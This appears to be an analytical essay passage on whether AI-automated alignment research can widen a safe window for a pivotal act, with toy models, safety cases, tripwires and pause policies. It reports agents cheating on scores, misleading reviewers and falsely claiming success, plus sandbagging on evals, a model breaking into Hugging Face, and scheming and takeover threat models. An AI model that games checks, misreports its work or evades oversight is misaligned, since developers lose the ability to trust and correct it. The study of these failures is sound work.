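| Each gain as a share of the last (*r*) | Highest value A approaches | Generation at which A reaches 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 140 | Never |
| 3/4 | 180 | Never |
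| 4/5 | 200 | Eighth |
| 9/10 | 300 | Fifth |
| 1 | No limit | Fourth |

If each gain is half the last, the gains are 20, 10, 5 and so on, and A never passes 140. If each gain is four fifths of the last, A passes 180 at the eighth generation. The plan works only if *r* is above three quarters, so a small change in *r* can determine whether there is ever a window.

Nobody has measured *r*. It could be high because later AIs are better researchers and companies can run more of them. It could be low because researchers solve the easy problems first and each new AI is harder to align than the last.

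A also has to stay ahead of the frontier, F, which the capability loop is pushing up. If *r* is four fifths and F starts at 90 and rises by 10 points per generation, then at the ninth generation F is 180 and A is about 187. Developers then have an AI that they can align and that is strong enough for the act. F overtakes A one generation later. If F rises by 12 points per generation instead, it goes from 174 to 186 at the eighth generation, when A is 183. In that case developers never have an alignable AI strong enough for the act, unless they deliberately build a weaker model than they could.

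Each generation also involves a *handover*, when developers decide to trust a new AI with the next round of research. If each handover has a 98% chance of going well, ten in a row have about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). Raising the overall chance to 95% would take about 99.5% reliability at each handover. A failure that developers notice and survive only delays them, so the reliability that matters is the chance of avoiding a failure that nobody notices.

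The 82% assumes that the failures are independent. If the only risk were a 2% chance of a hidden flaw that would ruin all ten handovers, the plan would have a 98% chance of success. But shared flaws also make it harder to know how reliable any handover is. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which one generation of AI writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next generation isn't scheming (covertly pursuing aims of its own). The papers might all rest on the same theory of how AI behaves, in which case they wouldn't be the ten separate reasons for confidence they appear to be.

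Suppose each of the ten papers' methods would miss a scheming AI 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, all ten methods miss it about six times in a million. But if the theory they share has a 5% chance of being wrong, and none of the methods works if it is wrong, all ten miss it slightly more than 5% of the time. A developer who assumed the misses were independent would underestimate that risk by a factor of more than 8,000.

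### How dangerous is alignment research?

AI can begin to widen the window only if it can do useful alignment research at a level that is already safe. Ngo thought AIs could help solve alignment in the range between human intelligence and the level at which an AI would decide to take over. He thought this range was wide, even if very deep problem-solving eventually leads AIs to pursue goals in the world.

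Yudkowsky considered alignment research more dangerous for an AI to do than designing nanotechnology, since alignment involves AI code and human psychology. He told Ngo that anyone with alignment methods good enough to have an AI do this research safely should perform some easier pivotal act first. If he is right, the plan is circular, because developers who could safely use AI to widen the window wouldn't need to. On the made-up scale, designing the nanosystems might take an AI of 180 and solving alignment one of 220, so developers who could safely use an AI of 220 could already have the nanosystems designed.

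He expected 98% of the first workable alignment solution to consist of keeping the AI away from dangerous subjects it didn't need. The other 2% would be having it think about one dangerous subject without finding a way to kill us.

Ngo and Yudkowsky seem to have had different jobs in mind. Yudkowsky was objecting to an AI that solves alignment outright, while the first generation in the model only has to raise A by 20 points. AIs already write the code that trains other AIs, and this hasn't required a system that could overthrow anyone. Testing whether a training method makes a chatbot less prone to flattery also requires much less insight into people than working out what humanity would want from a superintelligence. So some alignment research can clearly be done with capability below the danger threshold, D. Yudkowsky could still be right about the hardest part, in which case A would rise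 at first but stop before reaching R.

Carlsmith gives a reason to think AI will be capable of even expert-level alignment research before D. An AI capable of taking control from humanity would probably also be capable of top-level alignment research, since it would eventually have to make sure the AIs it built served its aims. He concludes that somebody will probably have AIs that can serve as alignment MVPs for at least some time before any loss of control.

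The word "eventually" is the weak point, because an AI that was excellent at hacking and mediocre at research could seize power first and work out how to align its successors later. The period Carlsmith expects could also be too short to matter.

### Judging the research

Carlsmith takes three objections to the plan most seriously. People may not be able to tell good alignment research from bad, the AIs may sabotage the research, and AIs capable enough to help may also be capable of escaping or seizing power.

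Carlsmith thinks that how well people can tell good work from bad depends on the kind of work. Some research, including much capability research, is judged mainly by whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, people can check the mathematics and test the predictions. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and futurism, people can only think about whether an argument is right, and they have a much worse record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science and would automate that first. AIs could then do an enormous amount of work on supervising other AIs, detecting schemers and predicting how a model trained on easy tasks will behave on hard ones, which would help people judge the conceptual work.

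He takes some comfort in other fields having the same difficulty, which should slow the automation of capability research too and give companies a reason to solve it. The comfort is limited because mistakes in other fields may do less harm, and capability research may be much easier to automate than science in general.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that the two kinds of alignment research can be separated so neatly. An experiment may show beyond dispute that a weak model is honest in certain tests, but somebody still has to decide how much this reveals about a stronger model in a situation nobody can safely create, and no experiment settles that. The researchers call this decision a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*, meaning one that has no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically unreliable.

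They argue that AI would make such mistakes harder to catch. Developers train AIs to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people overlook. Some will also be unlike human errors. An AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it, which a human researcher probably wouldn't do. Current models also oversell their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time.

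Other sciences survive bad judgement because later results correct it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an aether, and experiments eventually forced them to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues fear that alignment researchers won't get this chance, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead people to release a catastrophic AI before anyone found the mistake. This could happen even if the AIs involved weren't hostile.

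This fear applies mainly above D, since developers can survive a mistake below it. But they may not find the mistake, and a false assumption that did no harm at 120 could persist through several handovers and become fatal at 170. One commenter on Carlsmith's work was more hopeful, saying it seems hard to invent a compact theory that makes many correct predictions but contains a flaw that leads to loss of control.

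### AIs that don't want the plan to work

A scheming AI might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. In the model, this is worse than a generation that adds nothing, because the AI could convince its developers that A had risen to 160 when it was still 120. They would then build an AI with a capability of 150, believing this was safely below A.

Carlsmith sees three ways around this. The AIs may not scheme, developers may detect or prevent scheming, or developers may get good work out of AIs that are scheming. He finds the last option quite scary, and it probably depends on developers being able to judge the work on its merits. It is very uncertain how likely scheming is. One participant in an online discussion of Carlsmith's plan called it basically a toss-up for AIs able to automate safety research, and put the chance at around 40% without a special effort to prevent it.

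The AIs might also try to escape or manipulate people. Research gives them more opportunities to do this than most jobs, since they need computers and permission to run code. Barak adds in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that an AI scientist has to browse the web, use outside data and import other people's software, all of which give attackers a way in. So people would need fairly good defences against hijacked AIs before they could rely on AI to invent better defences.

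Barak also doubts that there is a brilliant idea for an AI scientist to discover. He expects safety to come from many imperfect layers, as in computer security, and some of them have to be in place beforehand. An AI that found every flaw in the world's software would be of little use if nobody had built a secure way to send out the repairs. The gain from each generation is therefore smaller than the research alone would suggest, because a method doesn't raise A for a company until the company adopts it.

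Carlsmith still thinks people have "a real shot at safely automating alignment research". He has no clever solution to the practical ways it could fail, such as too little data from a young field, too little computing power, or too little time. People would simply have to provide enough of each, and getting enough time may require slowing down AI development.

### Does the safety loop exist?

Connor Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, reject the plan altogether. They say it contains an "ordering error", because people have to achieve alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively. They argue that such plans assume a solution to alignment will appear at some point, without accounting for the work of finding it.

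This complaint is fair if the first AI researcher is already dangerous, but less convincing if it is below D, because developers can then use it without having solved alignment. They still need it to be honest about its research, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that the plan can't start if the first generation is scheming. But that is a much smaller requirement than aligning a superintelligence.

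The participants in that online discussion also disagreed about whether there is a safety loop at all. One of them argued that each advance in capability helps capability research at least as much as safety research, so the gap between them grows. On this view, safety research can catch up only if progress halts.

Another participant replied with a rough calculation for a company whose AIs are as good as the top human experts and trustworthy enough to try hard even when nobody can check their work. If the AIs supply three million years of labour per year at fifty times human speed, and a fifth of it goes to alignment, then in two months they do about as much alignment research as 10,000 experts could do in eight years, and in six months as much as those experts could do in 25. He thought this would probably be enough, even with the other four fifths spent making AI more capable, unless progress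 was very fast or alignment very difficult.

The calculation shows that safety research has to solve its own problems in time, but doesn't have to match capability research in hours worked. But the company in the example starts with AIs it can trust to do conceptual work, which is the hardest item on Carlsmith's list. The other participant objected that this was circular. The person who replied also conceded that with so much labour, each researcher would have rather little computing power, so theory would benefit more than experiments.

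### Experiments with automated researchers

Anthropic has tested Claude on parts of alignment research that a computer can score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a small version of the problem people will have when they supervise AIs smarter than themselves. A weak model judged which of two chatbot answers was better, making many mistakes, and the agents had to train a stronger model using only those judgements. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct judgements.

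Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. They got further when each started from a different line of research, because otherwise they soon converged on the same few ideas.

The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, though another good one failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they applied it badly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data used to develop them.

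The agents cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They found the right answer to a test question by submitting both possible answers and seeing which one raised their score. In the coding task, they bypassed the weak teacher by running the programs to see whether they worked. When the researchers fixed one loophole, the agents found others.

A second study that year, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), targeted misbehaviour directly. It covered ten common failures, including deception, flattery and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip, and post the result for the others to see. The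 agents couldn't copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and a method counted only if it didn't significantly damage the model's general abilities.

For each failure, the best method closed part of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour, from 26% for flattery to 96% for *reward hacking*, which is exploiting a flawed measure of success. For deception, it closed 82%. The methods also helped on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

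For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method, together covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human method on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best, while the humans couldn't revise theirs after seeing a result. The agents would probably keep this advantage in practice, since they cost roughly $4 an hour and the humans $150. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't change how well they did.

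In the experiment most relevant to the climb, Chen and colleagues had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, align a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. In about 60 hours Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own procedure.

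This is a real handover of one small step, and it nearly matched the human-run process. But the comparison covers only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, while Anthropic's training has to deal with many others. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvement would survive a lot of further training on other tasks. Estimating *r* would take at least two steps on the same scale, and this is only one.

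Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The agents usually revealed the cheating in their written reasoning, but the researchers warn that an AI that tried harder to win might not.

They also expect what they call "recursive self-alignment" to slow down. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour, but some failures may appear only when an AI works by itself for days, and testing a fix for those will take many long runs. Capability research gets feedback more easily, so they fear that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, which means a lower *r* in the model.

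The agents also need a score they can try to raise, and nobody has one for failures too new or too rare to have a test. A later version of the report has the more modest title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Fixing well-understood failures is useful and would free human researchers to work on the others. But above D, A depends on how an AI would behave if it had a real chance of taking over, and no benchmark measures that.

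### Work that nobody can score automatically

Epoch AI's tests of AI on its own work give some idea of how well AI does jobs that require judgement. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded six models by the standards it applies to its staff, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task to the AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

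Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models, including the two that rank highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the employee standard on any task.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's. The models in Epoch's October test did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work, and Anthropic's agents had a clear score to aim for. A model can also be very useful without meeting an employee's standard if someone corrects its work. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. So the tests are evidence about late 2026, not about a lasting limit.

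They do suggest that AI can't yet do the part of alignment research that confidence depends on. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their word limits too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An AI that made the same mistake while testing its successor might report that the successor had shown no sign of deception, when the test had cut it off before it could answer.

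A human expert would probably catch that error, but the plan eventually needs AIs to review most of the research, because people won't be able to read it all. AI models tend to favour their own output when they act as judges. If they judge safety research this way, a second AI from the same family may approve the first one's mistakes. Adding more reviewers from that family would then add little safety to a handover, though it would make the handover look safer.

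## How should one choose when neither limit is known?

Even if automated research raises the alignable limit, A, a project would have only rough guesses of A and of R, the capability a pivotal act requires. It would have to use those guesses to decide how capable an AI to build.

Suppose its best guess on the made-up scale is 180 for R and 150 for A. Its uncertainty about each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40, which means it sees about a two-thirds chance that the true value lies within 40 points of the guess. Suppose too that the two errors are independent. The gap A − R then has a mean of −30 and a standard deviation of √(40² + 40²), or about 57. A window exists if the gap is positive, and the chance of that is

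P(A > R) = 1 − Φ(30/57) ≈ 30%,

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives to values below *x*.

If both standard deviations are 15 instead, the chance falls to about 8%. The central guesses are equally unfavorable in both cases, but the window exists only if their combined error is more than 30 points in the right direction, and someone who knows little should expect large errors more often.

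"Nobody knows" is therefore a fair reply to someone who is certain that the window is closed, but it is just as fair a reply to an optimist. If the two guesses are swapped, raising the standard deviations from 15 to 40 lowers the chance of a window from 92% to 70%. Greater uncertainty moves both the optimist's and the pessimist's estimates towards 50%, but it can never raise the pessimist's above 50%.

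The errors in the two limits may also be correlated. Someone who misjudges how much a point of capability is worth will probably misplace both limits in the same direction, so the errors partly cancel in the gap between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a window falls from 30% to 23%.

### Missing a window that exists

Developers have to build an AI of some particular capability, *c*, and it lands in the window only if R ≤ *c* ≤ A. The chance of that is

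Φ((*c* − 180)/40) × [1 − Φ((*c* − 150)/40)].

The best single target is 165, halfway between the two guesses, and it succeeds only about 12.5% of the time.

| Target | Lands in the window | Alignable but too weak | Beyond A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 87% | 11% |
| 120 | 5% | 72% | 23% |
| 140 | 9.5% | 50% | 40% |
| 165 | 12.5% | 23% | 65% |
| 190 | 9.5% | 6% | 84% |

Targets of 140 and 190 are equally likely to succeed, but 140 is a much better choice. If an AI is too weak, the developers lose time and money but can build a stronger one. If its capability exceeds both A and the danger threshold, D, they may not survive. The target most likely to succeed overshoots A almost two times in three.

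Aiming lower doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces the chance of success along with the danger. At every target, an overshoot is more than four times as likely as a success. Suppose that every overshoot is fatal, which is too pessimistic, and that every shortfall is harmless, which is too optimistic. If *h* is the chance of landing in the window and *o* is the chance of overshooting, the attempt improves humanity's prospects only if the chance of surviving without it is below *h*/(*h* + *o*). That fraction is never more than about 19%, so a project with these beliefs should make the attempt only if it thinks catastrophe is at least 81% likely otherwise. This may be why pivotal acts appeal mostly to people who are very pessimistic about the alternatives.

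Knowing either limit exactly would raise the best achievable chance of success from 12.5% to 30%, which is the chance that a window exists. Developers who knew A could build right up to it, and those who knew R could build an AI that was only just strong enough. In the other 70% of cases, developers who knew only A would end up with an AI that was safe but too weak, while those who knew only R would end up with one they couldn't align, so it is safer to learn A first. Halving the uncertainty about either limit would raise the best achievable chance only to about 16%.

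Before anyone does the research, the new evidence could move the guesses either way, and on average the chance of a window stays at 30%. The earlier result, in which less uncertainty cut that chance to 8%, assumed the new evidence would confirm the old guesses.

### Tripwires

Real developers have *tripwires* rather than a scale from 100 to 200. Tripwires are capabilities dangerous enough to trigger protective measures. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six, including the ability to coach a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon and the ability to do all the work of a top AI company's main capability research teams at similar cost. A company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has such a capability, and to delay development if the safeguards aren't ready.

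When Karnofsky wrote, most tests were much easier than the dangerous tasks they were meant to warn about. A model that can't answer questions about biological weapons can't guide anyone through making one, but a model that answers them well might not be able to either. Karnofsky therefore recommends *limit evals*, the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. For biological weapons, the AI might have to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task that is as hard as making one. If it fails, it probably lacks the capability, provided the testers got its best work out of it. If it succeeds, it might still be less useful to a real terrorist than to a laboratory volunteer, but no harder test is available, so Karnofsky would have the company act as if the model had crossed the tripwire.

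A model that underperforms on purpose would defeat this method, and OpenAI has admitted that it probably couldn't catch GPT-6 Astra doing so. Tripwires also cover only the dangers that people have thought of. *Stop AI Now*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, compares this to playing chess against a much better player: you know you will lose, but not how. Tripwires are also mainly evidence about D. A model could cross all six and still be unable to design a brain scanner, and none of the six measures whether developers can align it.

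A threshold can be vague even when the capability is clearly defined. Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research also covers any AI that leads to a "dramatic acceleration" over the pace of 2022 to 2024. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and people could disagree about whether that counts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the coding company Magic for a similar gap. Magic promises to delay or pause development in the worst case, but gives no explicit threshold for a pause and doesn't explain what would count as sufficient containment.

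This ambiguity mattered in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own policy, at which the company has pledged to pause until it can build better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the threshold was crossed. The company paused some of its frontier work, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it did so because its policy required it or because the incident had alarmed it.

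### Safety cases

A safety case is supposed to do what a tripwire can't, by arguing that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, divide the possible arguments into four kinds:

- *Inability*: the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- *Control*: it couldn't cause one given the restrictions in place.
- *Trustworthiness*: it could, but it reliably behaves as intended.
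- *Deference*: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge it to be safe.

The first two kinds try to show that the AI is below D, and trustworthiness arguments try to show that it is no higher than A. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down the list as AI improves. An inability argument depends on testers thinking of roughly the same routes to catastrophe that the AI or its users would. A trustworthiness argument has to rule out rare situations that never came up in testing. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments on practicality, strength and how well they would work for very powerful AI, and none got full marks on all three.

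Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a misaligned AI could do severe harm only if it had both *situational awareness* (knowledge of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a top human expert, and that tests showed the model lacked at least one of them. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise its clarity but note that DeepMind never defines severe harm in it or says which staff would use the model and for what.

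The reviewers also found counterexamples to the premise about stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes. Nobody was hiding anything in either case, so these examples refute the claim about severe harm. They are weaker evidence about D, because an AI that wanted to disempower humanity would have to overcome people's response to the first disaster. DeepMind's premise might hold if it were restricted to takeovers.

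The reviewers' more fundamental concern is that an inability case depends on the model lacking certain capabilities, many of which AI companies are actively trying to build. Such a case therefore holds only for a short time. METR finds that time horizons double in 3.6 months, and the review took almost that long. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), from a British doctoral centre for safe AI, likewise finds that alignment researchers' approach to safety cases has significant limitations by the standards of established safety engineering.

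Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators also hear a *risk case*, in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous. This would help find routes that others had failed to imagine, because the experts would have a reason to look for them, but it wouldn't supply the missing evidence about AIs above D.

### MIRI changes its plan

In 2017 MIRI hoped a careful project would build an AI with just enough capability for a pivotal act. The plan depended heavily on starting early, because MIRI expected most approaches to AGI couldn't be made safe afterwards without delays of several years. The plan also needed an organisation that could stop. In a discussion under *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, a MIRI representative said "trustworthy command" meant, among other things, that non-technical managers wouldn't object if the technical leaders had to delete the code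 or abandon the project.

MIRI has changed course more than once. It says its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI and turned to alignment within about three years. Its 2017 research push largely failed, and in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT had made extinction from AI a subject of public discussion, it shifted much of its effort to communication. In 2025 it announced a research agenda for an "off switch" and drafted a treaty. It now says the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved alignment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a little more permissive, since it would keep current, safe AI applications available.

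MIRI could have reached this position without changing its estimate of R. If the best guess for A falls from 150 to 100, with standard deviations of 40, the chance of a window drops from 30% to 8% and the best target succeeds only 2.5% of the time. At that point almost any other plan looks better. MIRI hasn't become more hopeful since. In May it wrote that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods (MIRI, 2026).

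### Three ways to act on a guess

The policy closest to MIRI's old plan is to attempt the act with the least capability that suffices. A project can improve on a single target by raising capability in small steps and trying the act at each one. If it always recognises R on reaching it, it succeeds in the 30% of cases where a window exists and passes A first in the other 70%. If it gives up at 150, it succeeds 16% of the time and overshoots 46% of the time. These odds are better than any single target offers but still poor, and they assume that the project can keep trying without anyone else getting there first.

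A second policy is to stop where AI is useful but not yet dangerous, in what Carlsmith calls the sweet spot. If D were known to be 150, developers could stop just short of it without risking a takeover, and there would be a 23% chance that their AI was already strong enough for the act, nearly twice the best single target's chance of landing in the window. Yudkowsky would put the chance of a strong enough AI at zero, because he thinks R is always above D. But nobody knows D. If D is as uncertain as A, stopping at 110 still leaves a 16% chance of having gone too far, and only a 4% chance of having an AI strong enough for the act.

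The second policy doesn't require an act to be possible immediately, though, because it also gives people time to move the limits. If a pause let researchers raise the best guess for A from 150 to 180, the chance of a window would rise from 30% to 50%, and the best target would succeed 25% of the time. If they raised it to 210, the figures would be 70% and 42%. Halving the uncertainty about A gained less than four points, so in this model raising the limit helps much more than locating it a little more precisely.

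How far a pause would raise A depends on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured that. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models whether a regulator could promise both a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on delay. In the main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. That takes 17.2 months if a company devotes all its computing power to it, and the regulator can allow at most 30 months. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed.

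Gan prefers to do safety research first and then repeat the development that would otherwise have happened. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a company that starts a year late can match its old pace of capability research with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Even if research is only just productive enough for this plan, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including all the value from the first two years. The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measurements, so the percentages shouldn't carry much weight. The model is more informative about the order of the steps. Research may become more productive later, but a late pause can't undo risks that people have already taken.

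### Carlsmith's case for brakes

In 2026 Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argued for "building the brakes", so that people can slow AI development if they get stronger evidence that they need to. Safety research takes time even when AIs do most of it. Someone who admits that humanity might need that time, but opposes any serious restraint, is in effect planning for humanity to die if it does need it.

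He compares two kinds of game to answer the objection that no country would ever slow down. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You do better to race if your rival is racing. But if your rival is waiting, racing adds 40 points of risk, so you may well prefer to wait too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, while here both countries could be content to wait. Each must believe that the other will wait, however, and a government that thinks the risk is imaginary will race regardless.

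Delay also carries risks. Carlsmith discusses Bostrom's argument that, if only people now alive count, even ideal restraint should last a few years at most, because people die every year whom a safe superintelligence might have saved. Carlsmith puts an individual's background risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of a non-AI existential catastrophe at about 0.1% a year. By his reckoning, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that is easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades. By the same reasoning, demanding near-certainty before anyone proceeds could be a mistake, since the delay needed for the last small reductions in risk might do more harm than it prevents.

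Carlsmith's main doubts concern a real international pause. The computing power needed for a given level of performance has been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Inspectors can find data centres much more easily than ideas. Ending a pause safely also requires someone to approve the next system, and an international body that examined American safety cases might leak American methods to China. Giving a single project or country control would solve that but concentrate power dangerously.

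He concludes that a pause of a few years is feasible enough to be worth pursuing, and that people should use it for alignment research, much of it done by AI. The third policy is to halt first and make people smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares favour it because they think alignment needs researchers more intelligent than today's geniuses. A few years may be too short for this, since Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, and by one estimate fewer than 500 people are working directly on uploading. Enhanced people might also seek power for themselves.

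The choice between the second and third policies therefore depends less on R than on how long a halt could last and whether ordinary people with AI help could raise A in that time. Someone who thinks they can't has to hope for a long halt, however unlikely it is. Carlsmith thinks they might be able to, so he objects to giving up technical work and relying entirely on a ban.

### Braking at the last moment

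Stopping in the sweet spot means continuing until AI is very useful and then stopping quickly. *Stop AI Now* objects that this works only if people know where the danger begins, stop before they reach it, and remain able to stop until then. An international halt needs a decision by the US government, an agreement with China and the cooperation of all other countries, and each of those could take a long time.

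In the first example, the frontier would have to stop at about 99 for governments to be 90% sure of staying below A. If it is rising by two points a month and a halt takes a year to arrange, they would have to begin arranging it at 75. If the standard deviations were 15, they could wait until 107. An AI at 99 has only a 2% chance of being strong enough for a pivotal act, so a cautious halt would almost certainly come before AI could end the danger by itself.

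Waiting for an obvious signal could use up the margin. *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It) compares the present situation to that of alchemists who see their colleagues going mad but don't know that mercury is the cause. Clearer warnings may come, but they will help much more if people have already prepared.

Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, adds that human-level AI would be enormously valuable, so companies would lobby harder to keep improving it. It could also let someone in a garage do research that used to take a team of PhDs, which would make secret projects harder to catch. Company leaders would have to choose between a certain loss of profit and an uncertain risk of killing everyone, and they would be under great pressure to believe the risk was small.

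Some of those leaders are now asking for help. OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That supports Dickens's worry about companies deciding alone, but it also suggests that the will to stop can grow as the danger gets closer. Dickens allows for this, arguing that the public already dislikes AI and will dislike it more if it takes people's jobs. He also concedes that by the time governments have the support and machinery for a pause, pausing "as soon as possible" may already mean pausing at human-level AI.
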